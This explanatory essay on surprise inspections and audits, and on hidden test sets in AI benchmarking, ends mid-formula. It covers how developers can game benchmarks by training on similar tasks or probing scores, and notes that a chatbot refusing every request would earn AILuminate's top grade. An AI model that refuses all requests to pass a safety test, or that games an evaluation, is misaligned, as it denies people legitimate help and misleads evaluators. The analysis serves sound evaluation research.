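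Advisers know what the accountant will check, so the rule relies almost entirely on an unpredictable date. This makes sense for assets that a dishonest adviser could replace for a short time. If the accountant came every 30 June, an adviser who had taken clients' securities could borrow others for that week. If the adviser didn't know the date, they would have to keep the borrowed securities all year, which would probably cost more than the theft was worth.

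The rule is stricter than the general auditing standards because it requires at least one examination a year, with no notice. But if the accountant comes in February and never visits twice in one year, the adviser can still expect no further examination until the following January. Von Stengel's inspector has the same problem after making the only visit. The accountant could solve this problem by occasionally making a second visit in the same year, which the rule allows.

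### The limits of surprise

Auditors can surprise a company only to a limited extent, because they need its help. The Panel on Audit Effectiveness described the quandary that auditors can't complete an audit without management's cooperation, but managers are in a position to mislead them. Employees have to open the warehouse, export the ledger and find the invoices, which shows them what the auditor wants to see, so the finance department learns the contents of even an unpredictable sample within hours.

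HealthSouth's altered invoice shows what staff can do with that knowledge. The auditor can make such tampering harder by collecting the evidence itself. The IAASB mentions extracting data directly from the company's systems, which gives staff less opportunity to change it. The auditor could also copy the complete ledger before announcing which entries it will examine. Staff could still forge an invoice, but they could no longer remove the false entry or change its amount.

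Auditors also have to decide who in the company may know their plans. If an auditor suspects fraud involving management, the IAASB requires it to tell those charged with governance, usually the board of directors, and to discuss with them the procedures needed to complete the audit, unless the law prohibits it. This is reasonable because the board is supposed to supervise the managers. In a small company, however, the directors and managers may be the same people, so the auditor would be discussing its plans with the people it suspects.

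The most important limit is that the standard requires only "an element" of unpredictability, which can be very small. Suppose a retailer has 200 shops and its auditor makes an unannounced visit to one randomly chosen shop each year. This procedure is on the IAASB's list of examples and would probably satisfy the wording of the requirement. But each shop has only a 0.5 percent chance of a visit each year, which is unlikely to deter a manager unless a single discovery would end the manager's career or lead the auditor to inspect many other shops.

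One argument against setting a minimum is that the right amount of surprise differs between, say, a bank and a bakery. Another is that a fixed number would itself be predictable. If every auditor had to make exactly three unannounced visits, companies would know after the third that no more were coming. A standard setter could avoid this by requiring a minimum probability of a check for each site or class of records, which auditors could exceed. Neither the PCAOB nor the IAASB has done so.

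### What inspectors can check

Inspectors also check audit firms' work by selecting some of their audits and reading the files. These inspections depend on surprise too, and KPMG undermined them by using leaked lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect.

Unpredictability is difficult for inspectors to enforce because the standards set no minimum. Inspectors can criticise a file that contains no unpredictable procedure. But if the auditor made and recorded one unannounced visit, an inspector who thinks this was too little has to challenge the auditor's professional judgment without a required number to cite. It is unclear how many auditors do more than one such procedure.

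Before SAS 99 made unpredictability a requirement, the Panel on Audit Effectiveness drew on an examination of 126 audits by the eight largest firms, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Head of Audit Effectiveness Panel Speaks Out*. The reviewers checked whether auditors had looked at non-standard entries, though they did not measure unpredictability. Non-standard entries, which managers usually initiate themselves outside the routine processing of transactions, are one of the obvious places to look for management fraud. The Panel on Audit Effectiveness reports that the reviewers agreed with the auditors' assessment of the risk of fraudulent reporting in virtually every case, but that in about 31 percent of the audits, the auditors had done nothing to identify and review non-standard entries.

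## What field studies and experiments show about surprise checks

Auditing boards require surprise because they expect it to deter or expose fraud. This is hard to test because a regulator that starts making surprise visits may also make more visits, or send inspectors to places it already suspects. To isolate the effect of surprise, a study has to compare cases that have the same number of checks and the same penalties, and differ only in how well the audited party can predict the checks.

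### A published monitoring calendar

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses more than 1,200 air-quality monitoring sites to decide whether counties meet the national limits on particles in the air. Much of the monitoring is manual and expensive, so between 2001 and 2013 about 42 percent of the monitors ran only one day in six. The EPA published each year's monitoring dates in advance. Counties had reason to care about those dates, because exceeding the limits means stricter permits for local factories and can cost a county federal highway money.

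Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite readings to compare particle pollution on monitored and unmonitored days near 1,193 sites in 563 counties, where monitoring took place every sixth day. Pollution was 1.6 percent higher on unmonitored days. The monitored day falls equally often on each day of the week, so weekly patterns should not explain the difference, and it is hard to think of a natural cause that would clean the air every sixth day.

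Zou also looked at places where nobody had a reason to game the calendar. There was no gap around monitors that ran every day, or around more than 800 monitors for other hazardous pollutants, which mostly followed the same calendar but had no legal limit attached. At 490 sites, a gap of about 2.1 percent closed after the EPA's one-in-six-day monitor was retired. Pollution rose on the formerly monitored days and hardly changed on the others, so polluters had apparently been cutting emissions on monitored days without shifting them to other days.

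The average gap is small, but it was more than 7 percent when a county's readings for the previous month had been above 15 micrograms per cubic metre, the annual limit at the time. When the air had recently been clean, there was no gap. Suppose a county's monitor records an average of 14.5 micrograms and the five unmonitored days are 7 percent dirtier. The true average is then

$$14.5 \times \frac{1 + 5 \times 1.07}{6} \approx 15.3,$$

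which is over the limit. This assumes that pollution at ground level varies in proportion to the satellite reading, which covers the whole column of air at about 10:30 in the morning.

It is less clear who was responsible. Factories don't usually see last month's monitor readings, but local governments do, and they can issue public warnings that ask residents to drive less and save energy. Zou found that these warnings were 10 percent more likely to start on a monitored day. That amounts to only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in his data, so warnings alone can't explain much of the gap. Large gaps were more common in counties with many wood-product manufacturers, which often run below capacity and can probably shift production more easily than power stations can.

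The same county faces the same limits on all six days and differs only in what it knows about the monitor, so this is good evidence that people exploit a predictable check. It doesn't show that random dates would make the air cleaner. If the monitor ran on one random day in six, cutting back on any given day would have only a sixth of the benefit, and a county might stop doing it. But the readings would then reflect the air people breathe, which is a good enough reason to randomise the dates.

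### Withdrawing the calendar

Zou found a gap of less than 0.3 percent, not statistically significant, at sites that ran one day in three. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) found a gap of about 9 percent at sites on the same schedule between 2014 and 2020; its analysis of sites that ran one day in six was inconclusive. The evaluation covered later years than Zou's study and used a finer measure that combines satellite data with monitor readings and weather, but it is unclear why the results differ so much.

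The inspector general also found that pollution was about 4 percent higher when *daily* monitors were off. These monitors have no scheduled days off, so the calendar can't be the cause. Local agencies may be scheduling maintenance for days when they expect dirty air. The cause may also be innocent, such as heatwaves that both worsen pollution and make equipment fail. Something similar could account for part of the 9 percent gap.

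When the inspector general examined sites one by one, 151 of 423 intermittent sites (35.7 percent) had significantly worse air on the intermittent schedule's off days, compared with 22 of 609 daily sites (3.6 percent). With a conventional 5 percent test, chance alone would put about 2.5 percent of sites in this group, so the rate for daily sites is not much higher than expected. The rate for intermittent sites is far higher, but sites on the same calendar aren't independent, because a few large smoke episodes on unmonitored days could affect many of them at once. The inspector general does not claim the results prove wrongdoing at any particular site. The EPA's air office replied that its own analyses did not support the findings, but it did not share them.

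Separate evidence suggests that some agencies switch monitors off strategically. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou tested whether monitors stopped working when the local government had forecast high pollution. One monitor in Jersey City took 33 percent fewer samples on days with a pollution alert. Among more than 1,300 monitors across the country, they found clusters with similar behaviour in 14 metropolitan areas. A random sampling schedule would not solve this problem, because the people with something to hide operate the monitors.

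In December 2024, after the inspector general raised concerns, the EPA stopped posting the calendar but did not make the schedule less predictable. This is probably a weak remedy. State and local agencies still receive the dates because their technicians have to visit the sites, and Zou's evidence points partly to local governments. If a monitor runs on a fixed cycle, a factory manager who sees a technician collect a filter can also work out the later dates.

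Random dates would be harder to guess, but the EPA chose a regular schedule to keep down the states' costs. The problem is shrinking because the share of sites that run intermittently fell from 58 percent in 2014 to 20 percent in 2023. Polluters can also game constant monitoring if they see the results quickly enough. The inspector general describes a company in Texas that received readings from a nearby monitor every five minutes and allegedly used them to time its emissions.

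### Unannounced visits to drug factories

An unannounced inspection could expose problems that a factory would otherwise hide. In May 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced that it would carry out more unannounced inspections of foreign plants that make food and medicines for Americans. According to Xtalks' *Unannounced FDA Inspections Expand Abroad*, the FDA had typically given foreign plants notice, often weeks ahead, but had more often inspected American plants without warning. The change followed a pilot programme in India and China that Congress had ordered, as RAPS's *Unannounced FDA inspections have started in India, not China* explains.

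Xtalks reports that inspectors found more than twice as many serious deficiencies at foreign plants as at American ones, even though the foreign plants had advance warning. But the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found similar levels of deficiencies at both, according to DCAT Value Chain Insights' *FDA & Foreign Mfg Inspections*. Neither comparison is strong evidence about the effect of surprise, because foreign and American plants differ in many ways besides the notice they get.

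Comparing announced and unannounced inspections within one country would be better, but it could still mislead if inspectors save surprise visits for plants they distrust. Suppose, as an invented example, that 40 percent of the distrusted plants and 20 percent of the others have serious problems they couldn't hide even with notice. If the FDA inspects the distrusted plants without warning and the others with notice, its unannounced inspections will find serious problems twice as often, even though surprise made no difference.

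The FDA could avoid this by tossing a coin for each plant due for inspection to decide whether it gets notice. Citeline's *US FDA Takes A Scientific Look At Hot-Button Issue* reported that the agency was planning a controlled comparison based on a statistical model. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) had also recommended that the FDA follow leading practices in designing the pilot.

Even perfectly random assignment of surprise inspections would mainly measure how much plants can hide when they have time to prepare. To learn whether the threat of surprise makes plants safer all year, the FDA would have to tell some plants that all their future inspections will be unannounced, then compare them with other plants several years later. If the policy worked, inspectors would probably find more problems at first and fewer later, so a fall in the number of violations found by surprise visits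 could be a sign of success.

### Brazil's audit lottery

In Brazil, the federal comptroller's office has selected municipalities for audit by public lottery since 2003. It soon settled on drawing 60 municipalities at a time from all those with up to 500,000 inhabitants. After each draw, it randomly selects which projects to inspect, such as the construction of a school, and sends 10 to 15 auditors for a week or two. The auditors can't inspect other projects on their own initiative. A mayor therefore can't predict whether the auditors will come or what they will examine.

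The lottery had selected some municipalities more than once, so Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, could compare municipalities on their first audit with those that had been audited before. Because the lottery chose both groups, they should otherwise be alike on average. Corruption was about 8 percent lower in the municipalities with a past audit. The researchers also tested whether mayors had only learned to hide corruption better, and found no support for this.

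Both groups had the same chance of being drawn, so in theory a past audit should have made little difference. Avis and colleagues suggest that mayors don't know how likely future audits are and raise their estimate after experiencing one. In municipalities with local media, where mayors are most likely to hear about audits elsewhere, each additional audited neighbour reduced corruption by 7.5 percent. Fear of punishment seems to have been the main motive. A past audit made legal action 20 percent more likely, and in the study's model legal consequences explain 72 percent of the reduction in corruption.

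Random audits can therefore reduce corruption, but this comparison doesn't show that they work better than announced ones, because every municipality in it faced the same lottery. The reduction is also modest. In a sample of audit reports, auditors found that 30 percent of audited funds had been diverted, and an 8 percent reduction from that level would leave more than 27 percent diverted.

Avis and colleagues also describe an experiment that Zamboni and Litschig studied in 2015. In May 2009 the comptroller's office told 120 municipalities that it would draw 30 of them for audit a year later. This raised their audit risk by about 20 percentage points, and the share of local purchasing processes that involved waste or corruption fell by about 20 percent. The municipalities outside this group still faced random audits, so the experiment measures the effect of a higher chance of audit rather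 than of surprise.

In Puerto Rico, audit reports that came out shortly before an election reduced corruption, but the effect disappeared in later rounds. Avis and colleagues note that Brazilian politicians, unlike those in Puerto Rico, couldn't anticipate their audits. That may be why the effect lasted longer in Brazil, although the two places differ in many other ways.

### A certain audit of village roads

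An audit can also deter when everyone knows it is coming. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) reports an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build gravel roads with public money, typically about $8,800 per village. Normally a village had a 4 percent chance of a government audit. In 283 randomly selected villages, officials learned before construction that auditors would certainly come, during or after the work, and would read their findings aloud at a village meeting.

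Olken needed a measure of corruption that did not depend on these auditors. After the roads were finished, his engineers dug ten holes at random places in each to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel the builders had used. They also asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages, and built four short test roads to learn how much material normally goes missing without theft. Nobody told the villagers about the engineers' survey until the surveyors arrived. Olken then compared the estimated cost of each road with what the village claimed to have spent.

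In the villages without a guaranteed audit, 27.7 percent of the spending on the main items was missing, compared with 19.2 percent in the audited villages, a reduction of almost a third. The size of the effect is somewhat uncertain. For the roads alone, one analysis gives a reduction of only 4.8 percentage points, which is not statistically significant, but when smaller works such as drains and retaining walls are included, all the estimates are close to 9 points. The engineers finished before the final audits, and villages that had already had an early audit did no better than those still waiting, so the threat of an audit seems to have caused most of the reduction.

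Advance notice did little harm here because a village that has left out a third of the gravel from a road can't put it back for the auditors' visit and remove it afterwards. A factory, by contrast, can cut its emissions for one monitored day. Surprise is most valuable for checking things that people can fix temporarily and cheaply, and it adds less when the evidence is permanent.

Project officials did, however, adapt to what the auditors examined. The auditors inspected the accounts and the construction site but didn't ask who had been hired, and officials in the audited villages gave more jobs to their relatives. Olken thinks hiring relatives may have been a substitute for stealing, though he acknowledges that officials who were nervous about the audit may have wanted workers they could trust.

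Almost a fifth of the money still went missing when an audit was certain. One likely reason is that punishment was far from certain. The auditors reported problems in 90 percent of the villages, but these were mostly procedural, such as missing receipts, and would not have been enough for a prosecution. Audits reduced missing spending most where the village head faced re-election within two years and had more to lose. Olken's estimates imply that it fell to about 6 percent in those villages.

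The Indonesian experiment and the one with 120 Brazilian municipalities both raised the chance of an audit, but the Brazilian one spread its audits more widely. For every audit in Brazil, there was a reduction of about 20 percent in four municipalities. For every audit in Indonesia, there was a reduction of about 30 percent in one village. The countries, offences and measures are too different for a precise comparison, but the results are consistent with the idea that drawing at random from a published list is often better than checking everything on a shorter one.

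Neither experiment isolates the effect of surprise. Olken could have come closer by adding a group of villages that were sure to be audited but believed the chance was 4 percent. Those villages would presumably have stolen about as much as the villages without a guaranteed audit, because an audit can't deter people who don't expect it. Of the studies here, only Zou's holds the number of checks constant and varies what people can foresee. It shows how people exploit a predictable check, but it doesn't test a random one.

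### What random assignment costs

Inspectors often have some idea which sites have problems, but they can't use that knowledge if every site is picked at random. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) studied this in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* with the environmental regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat. They doubled the inspection rate for a randomly selected group of industrial plants and required the regulator to assign the extra inspections at random. These plants complied only slightly more than the others.

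The extra inspections found fewer extreme violators than the inspections the regulator chose itself. On its own, the regulator inspected half of the plants less than once a year and might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. According to Duflo and colleagues, the inspections it chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have. This figure comes from simulations with a model fitted to the experiment, so it depends on the model being roughly right. In a 2014 version of the paper, they estimated that the average inspection cost a plant about half as much in the experimental group as in the comparison group.

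This is a serious objection to choosing sites with equal probability, but inspectors' judgment also has limits. Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator had poor information about how much the plants polluted. If it visits only the plants it suspects, it will rarely discover that it suspected the wrong ones, and a plant with a good reputation can pollute with little risk.

### Why auditors need a random device

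Experiments suggest that auditors can learn, to some extent, to counter this by deliberately checking some unlikely places. Hoffman and Zimbelman (2009), in *Do Strategic Reasoning and Brainstorming Help Auditors Change Their Standard Audit Procedures in Response to Fraud Risk?*, gave audit managers a case based on a real fraud. Those prompted to think about how the company's managers might evade the usual procedures made more effective changes to the audit plan. Bowlin (2011), in *Risk-Based Auditing, Strategic Prompts, and Auditor Sensitivity to the Strategic Risk of Fraud*, found that auditors tended to neglect accounts that looked low-risk, but that prompting them to consider the other side's strategy reduced this tendency.

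But dishonest managers can think strategically too. If they learn that auditors have started checking small invoices, they can move the false ones to the middle of the range, and the auditors then have to guess that they did. Choosing invoices at random ends this contest because the choice involves no reasoning that managers could anticipate.

Auditors also can't replace the random draw by picking items by hand. *Haphazard Sampling* (Hall, Higson and colleagues, 2012) traced the bias in hand-picked, or "haphazard", samples to features of the list that influence which entries people choose. A cheat who knows the bias can exploit it. In the earlier example, auditors drew 59 invoices from a set in which 5 percent were false. If staff put the false invoices where an auditor is only a quarter as likely as average to pick them, each pick has a 1.25 percent chance of finding one, and the chance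 of finding any in 59 picks falls from 95 percent to about 52 percent.

Random selection can give some sites a higher chance of inspection than others. Suppose a regulator can inspect 30 of 100 plants and suspects 20 of them. It could draw 14 of the 20 suspects and 16 of the other 80 at random. Each suspect would then have a 70 percent chance of an inspection and every other plant a 20 percent chance, so the regulator would still use most of what its inspectors know.

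Because these chances are known, the regulator can also estimate how many violators it missed. If it finds violations at 7 of the 14 suspects and 2 of the 16 others, it can divide each number by the chance of inspection, which gives

$$\frac{7}{0.7} + \frac{2}{0.2} = 10 + 10 = 20$$

violators in total. The second estimate is rough because it rests on only two plants, but it suggests that half of the violators are plants the regulator had trusted.

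## Public, semi-private and private test sets in AI evaluation

An AI evaluator can rarely publish the full list of questions it might ask, even if it draws the actual test from that list at random, because a developer could easily train a model on all of them. By contrast, a regulator can publish the list of plants it might inspect, as long as it chooses which ones to visit at random.

Evaluators call their hidden questions private, semi-private, held-out or sequestered, but different evaluators may use the same word for different arrangements. These labels are less informative than details of who can read the questions, who runs the model and what the developer gets back.

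| Tier | Who can read the items | Who runs the model | What the developer gets back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Anyone | The result on every item |
| Semi-private | The evaluator, and the developer if it keeps what reaches its servers | The developer's servers, when the evaluator sends a question | Usually a total score |
| Private | The evaluator and perhaps a few partners | The evaluator, or a host it trusts | A total score, or nothing until a contest ends |

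The same test set can be private for one model and semi-private for another. If a company has published a model's weights, an evaluator can run the model on its own computers without sending the questions to anyone. If the evaluator then sends the same questions to another company's API, the set is only semi-private for that company.

In a semi-private run, the developer receives the questions without the answer key. This gives limited protection, because a company with expert staff, or a better model next year, can work out many of the answers. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, contrast this with the SAT, the American college admissions test. People who take the SAT remember only some of it, whereas an AI evaluator has to send the full text of every question to the developer's servers.

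### Kaggle's two leaderboards

Developers can also work out a hidden test's answers from their scores. Suppose the test has 100 yes-or-no questions and a developer may submit answers as often as it likes. It can change one answer at a time, resubmit, and see whether the score goes up. After about 100 submissions, it has the complete answer key.

A contestant can also be misled by its scores without trying to cheat. Suppose a team submits 100 versions of a program, each of which can solve 20 percent of such tasks on average, and the test has 120 tasks. By luck alone, the best version will score about 29 percent. If the team picks that version and runs it on new tasks, it will probably score about 20 percent again. (This assumes that the versions succeed on different tasks independently. Similar versions would vary less.)

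Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, deals with both problems by keeping two leaderboards. As Truong and colleagues describe, participants get public feedback during a contest, but a hidden test set decides the final ranking. The labels can be confusing because the "public" leaderboard usually shows scores on items whose answers are hidden. The "private" leaderboard covers the remaining items and appears only after the deadline, when nobody can use it to adjust an entry.

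### ARC-AGI

The ARC-AGI tests have unusually explicit tiers. François Chollet, an AI researcher, introduced the first version in 2019. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit he founded with Mike Knoop in 2024, now runs the tests. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, a model sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, so the model must discover the rules and the goal.

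ARC-AGI-2 has a large public training set and three evaluation sets, one public, one semi-private and one private, with 120 tasks each. According to eWeek, the ARC Prize Foundation calibrated the three evaluation sets so that their scores are comparable. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones and 55 private ones, according to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

The private set is for contests, and only a few trusted partners have access to it. In the 2025 contest on Kaggle, ARC Prize used the semi-private tasks for the live leaderboard and reported scores on the private tasks once, at the end. Teams had to publish their code before they received those scores, so they couldn't decide whether to share it based on whether they had won. The winners scored 24 percent with a fairly small model of 4 billion parameters. A company that sells access to a large model could not enter that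 model without handing over its weights.

Commercial models run on the semi-private set instead. ARC Prize chooses which ones to test and requires every provider to agree to zero data retention, meaning the provider keeps no prompts or outputs after answering. ARC Prize also leaves web search off, because a model's search queries could carry parts of the test onto the internet. Providers of commercial APIs must earn more than $10 million a month, on the theory that companies with so many customers are under pressure to make their models work well in general. This is only partly reassuring, because companies also like to quote their ARC-AGI scores when they launch a product.

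A "verified" score is one that ARC Prize measured itself on hidden tasks. For ARC-AGI-2, it reports the percentage of semi-private tasks solved and the cost, often testing a model at several levels of reasoning effort. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model scored 90.4 percent at the highest level and 88.3 percent at the next. Each score applies only to the version tested. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 76 percent on ARC-AGI-1's semi-private set, and 88 percent with far more computing power. o3-medium, a version that OpenAI later released to the public, scored 53 percent.

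An ARC-AGI-3 score measures efficiency as well as success. If a person needs $h$ actions to complete a level and the model needs $a$, the model gets

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

for that level, up to a cap. A model that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 therefore scores 1 percent. Later levels count for more than earlier ones, and levels that the model fails to complete score zero.

ARC Prize reports ARC-AGI-3 results with two kinds of harness, the software that connects the model to the game. The standard harness is the same for all companies and lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The other uses the company's own features for managing long conversations, including reasoning that ARC Prize can't see. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score on the semi-private games is 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 99.9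 percent with OpenAI's features. A reader who knows only that the games were hidden can't tell which score to expect.

Those runs cost about $26,000 and $19,000 at retail prices, although ARC Prize's testing policy caps each semi-private run at $10,000. It is unclear how the cap applies to these runs.

Outside developers can also ask ARC Prize to verify an open-source system. ARC Prize reads the code to check that it doesn't log the tasks or send them to unknown services, then runs it on the hidden tasks. It accepts the resulting score only if it is within 3 percentage points of the public-set score for ARC-AGI-2, or within 15 for ARC-AGI-3. The wider margin allows for sets of different difficulty, but ARC Prize's documents conflict on which ARC-AGI-3 set is harder. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as easier than the hidden ones, while the testing policy describes them as harder than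 the semi-private ones.

### Safety prompts and software bugs

AILuminate tests whether chatbots respond safely to prompts about 12 kinds of hazard, such as violent crime, self-harm and privacy. It comes from MLCommons, an industry association whose working group included researchers from companies such as Google, Meta and NVIDIA (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025, *AILUMINATE*). For each language, it has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 hidden ones, 1,000 for each hazard.

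MLCommons offers four tests. A free demo uses a tenth of the practice prompts. An offline practice test uses all of them with an openly available model as the judge, and an online practice test uses the private judge that also scores the official test. Only the official test uses the complete hidden set of 12,000 prompts. Developers can see how the judge classified each practice prompt, but after the official test they get only an overall grade and a grade for each hazard. A model earns the top grade only if it responds unsafely to fewer than 0.1 percent of the prompts, or fewer than 12.

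MLCommons calls the hidden prompts private, but they are semi-private by the definition used here when an online test sends them to a server that the chatbot's vendor controls. MLCommons sees little or no long-term incentive to cheat, which seems optimistic for a test that is supposed to inform purchasers. The organization also keeps the judge secret, which makes it harder to tune a chatbot to the judge's mistakes. But a chatbot that refused every request would get the top grade, because AILuminate doesn't measure usefulness. MLCommons acknowledges this possibility and considers such a system an outlier.

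Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, divides its coding test SWE-bench Pro into three sets. In the test, a model must fix bugs or add features in real software. Of the 1,865 tasks, 731 are public, 858 are held out and 276 form a commercial set drawn from the private code of start-ups. Scale AI publishes scores on the commercial set but not its tasks.

The held-out tasks in SWE-bench Pro are only partly secret. They come from open-source projects, so a model may have trained on the code and even on the fix that the test asks for. Scale AI hides which projects and changes it selected, so developers can't prepare for those tasks in particular, but a model may still have seen them in training. To reduce that risk, Scale AI chose projects with restrictive licences, hoping that developers would avoid training on them. The commercial set protects against both problems,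 because its code was never public. But if Scale AI tests a model through its developer's API, it has to send the start-ups' code to that developer.

### Sequestered government data

Government testers have used private sets for much longer. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement standards, has tested face recognition software for over two decades in what it long called the Face Recognition Vendor Test. Vendors give NIST a compiled program, and NIST runs it on its own computers with photographs the vendors never receive. Truong and colleagues report that NIST often keeps these photographs secret even after a test ends. NIST publishes detailed results, which the industry and government agencies use widely.

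NIST's arrangement is harder to copy for the largest AI models, because their developers rarely hand over the weights and the models need much more expensive hardware. Evaluators without the weights have to rely on the developer's promises.

### A promise not to keep the questions

A semi-private test set stays semi-private even if the developer promises zero data retention, because the evaluator can't verify that the developer keeps that promise. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) accordingly describes the semi-private tasks as carrying some risk of leakage.

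ARC Prize nevertheless refused to test without the promise. In June 2026 Anthropic began keeping all prompts and outputs of its most capable models for 30 days, even for business customers that previously had zero retention. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that ARC Prize then declined to run its verified tests on one of these models, Claude Fable 5.

Anthropic had a reasonable motive for retaining data. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks show up only across many requests, such as sending hundreds of variations of a forbidden prompt until one works. By default, none of its staff can read the stored conversations. Reviewers can open them only in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags possible harm, and a log records each access.

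For coloured grids and small games, the added risk was probably modest, because safety filters are unlikely to flag them. Retention for safety monitoring exposes the most sensitive tests more, such as those of skills useful for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Their prompts look like the misuse that the filters are meant to detect, so they are the most likely to reach a human reviewer, and Anthropic may keep flagged data for longer than 30 days.

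CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that Anthropic changed course within three months, after complaints from business customers. Anthropic's help page now offers zero retention to some organisations. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists scores for Fable 5 on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 but none on ARC-AGI-3. The page doesn't date the test runs, so it is unclear whether ARC Prize waited for zero retention or was more willing to expose its older tasks.

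### Learning the format from a public set

A developer can prepare for a private test set without seeing it if a public set of the same kind exists. It can have a model generate thousands of similar tasks and solve them, then check the solutions automatically and train on the correct ones. The foundation believes that this has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, intentionally or not. Its evidence includes a reasoning trace from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC-AGI stores colours as numbers, and the test prompt neither named ARC-AGI nor explained the numbers, but the model correctly wrote that 3 was green and 6 was magenta. This shows that the model knew the format, but not that it had seen any hidden task, because the public files use the same colour code.

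Evaluators have to choose how closely the public test set should resemble the hidden one. MLCommons draws its practice and hidden prompts from the same pool and balances them so that a chatbot should score about the same on both, which lets developers predict their official grade. MLCommons asks developers not to train on the practice prompts, because the practice score would then no longer predict the official one, but it can't stop them.

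For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize deliberately made the hidden games different from the public ones, with mostly different mechanics, and it leaves scores on the public games off its official leaderboard. To show how little those scores mean, it released a program that gets 100 percent on the public games by replaying human players' moves. As a result, even honest developers can learn little from the public games about how their systems will score on the hidden ones.

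How well this has worked is unclear. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent in July 2026, nearly four times the previous record, and ARC Prize attributed the lead to stronger reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed the model after the format had become public and could have trained it on similar games. On Witness, a private test of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5's gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on that kind of game, though his test can't identify what training data Anthropic used. Better reasoning and training on similar games could both have contributed.

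### Reusing a private set

When an evaluator reuses a private test set for years, each score reveals a little about the items, even though no developer has read them, and contestants keep the methods that scored well. ARC-AGI-1's private set was used in contests from 2020, when the winner scored about 20 percent, to 2024, when the best score was 53.5 percent. Much of the improvement probably came from a real advance: programs that continue to train on each new task while solving it. Some of it may have come from contestants choosing methods that had already worked on those particular tasks. Evaluators could help readers judge the effect of reuse by publishing how many scores they have given out on each hidden set.

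Some contests can avoid reusing test items. In one AIcrowd contest, the test items are small neural networks that a program generates at random. The organisers rank the finalists on a new batch made from unused random seeds, as they explain in *Phase 1 final evaluation question*. This works where a program can produce any number of suitable items. ARC Prize can't replace 55 ARC-AGI-3 games for every contest, because its designers build each game by hand and test it on ten people.

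### Reproducing a hidden score

Anyone can rerun a public test to check a claimed score, but outsiders can't do this with a hidden test, so they need some other reason to believe the result. ARC Prize publishes its testing code, the settings for each model and the model's answers on public tasks. Outsiders can check that the procedure gives the published result on those tasks, but they have to trust that ARC Prize followed the same procedure with the hidden ones. A panel of academics reviews its methods but doesn't check every result.

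Even the evaluator sometimes can't reproduce a semi-private score, because the company may have changed or withdrawn the model. Repeating a run also costs money and exposes the questions again. ARC Prize runs each semi-private test only once, so an unlucky result stays on the record. If a private contest requires teams to publish their code, however, the host can rerun the same program without showing the tasks to anyone.

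Truong and colleagues recommend keeping a test's content private while publishing its design, including what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. Outsiders can then criticise the test, but they still can't confirm a particular score.

Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, makes a different compromise. The organisers published 2,500 questions and held back others to check whether models had overfitted to the published ones. Anyone can reproduce a score on the public questions. The held-out questions can show that such a score is inflated, but only if the organisers test the same model on them and publish the result.

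## What score gaps between public and hidden tests measure

An evaluator who suspects that scores on a public test are inflated can build a hidden set of items as similar as possible to the public ones and run the same models on both. If a model scores 80 percent on the public items and 70 percent on the hidden ones, the gap is 10 percentage points. This gap measures contamination, or tuning to the public items, only if the two sets are equally difficult and have the same format. Both sets also need enough items to make chance an unlikely explanation.

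The easiest way to get two equally difficult sets is to collect all the items first and divide them at random. Kaggle usually does this for its public and private leaderboards. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared the two leaderboards in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions. Although contestants could tune their entries to the public scores, the private scores were close to the public ones in most competitions. Repeated feedback from a hidden test therefore seems to do less harm than many people expected. But the contestants never saw the answers, so the study can't show what happens when test items get into training data.

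When a test has been fully public for years, researchers have to write a new matching test to compare it with. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) introduced GSM1k, more than 1,000 new problems written to match GSM8K, a public set of school arithmetic problems. Some families of models did clearly worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time did about equally well on both sets.

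The hard part of building a hidden test is matching its questions to the public ones. *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) created a hidden counterpart to part of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The new questions passed all four tests of whether they could be distinguished from the old ones. Of the 20 models compared, several had substantially inflated scores. Another useful check is to run a model whose training ended before the public test appeared. It can't have seen either set, so it should score about the same on both if they match.

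### How large a gap has to be

If a model gets a share $p_1$ of $n_1$ public items right and a share $p_2$ of $n_2$ hidden items, the standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}.$$

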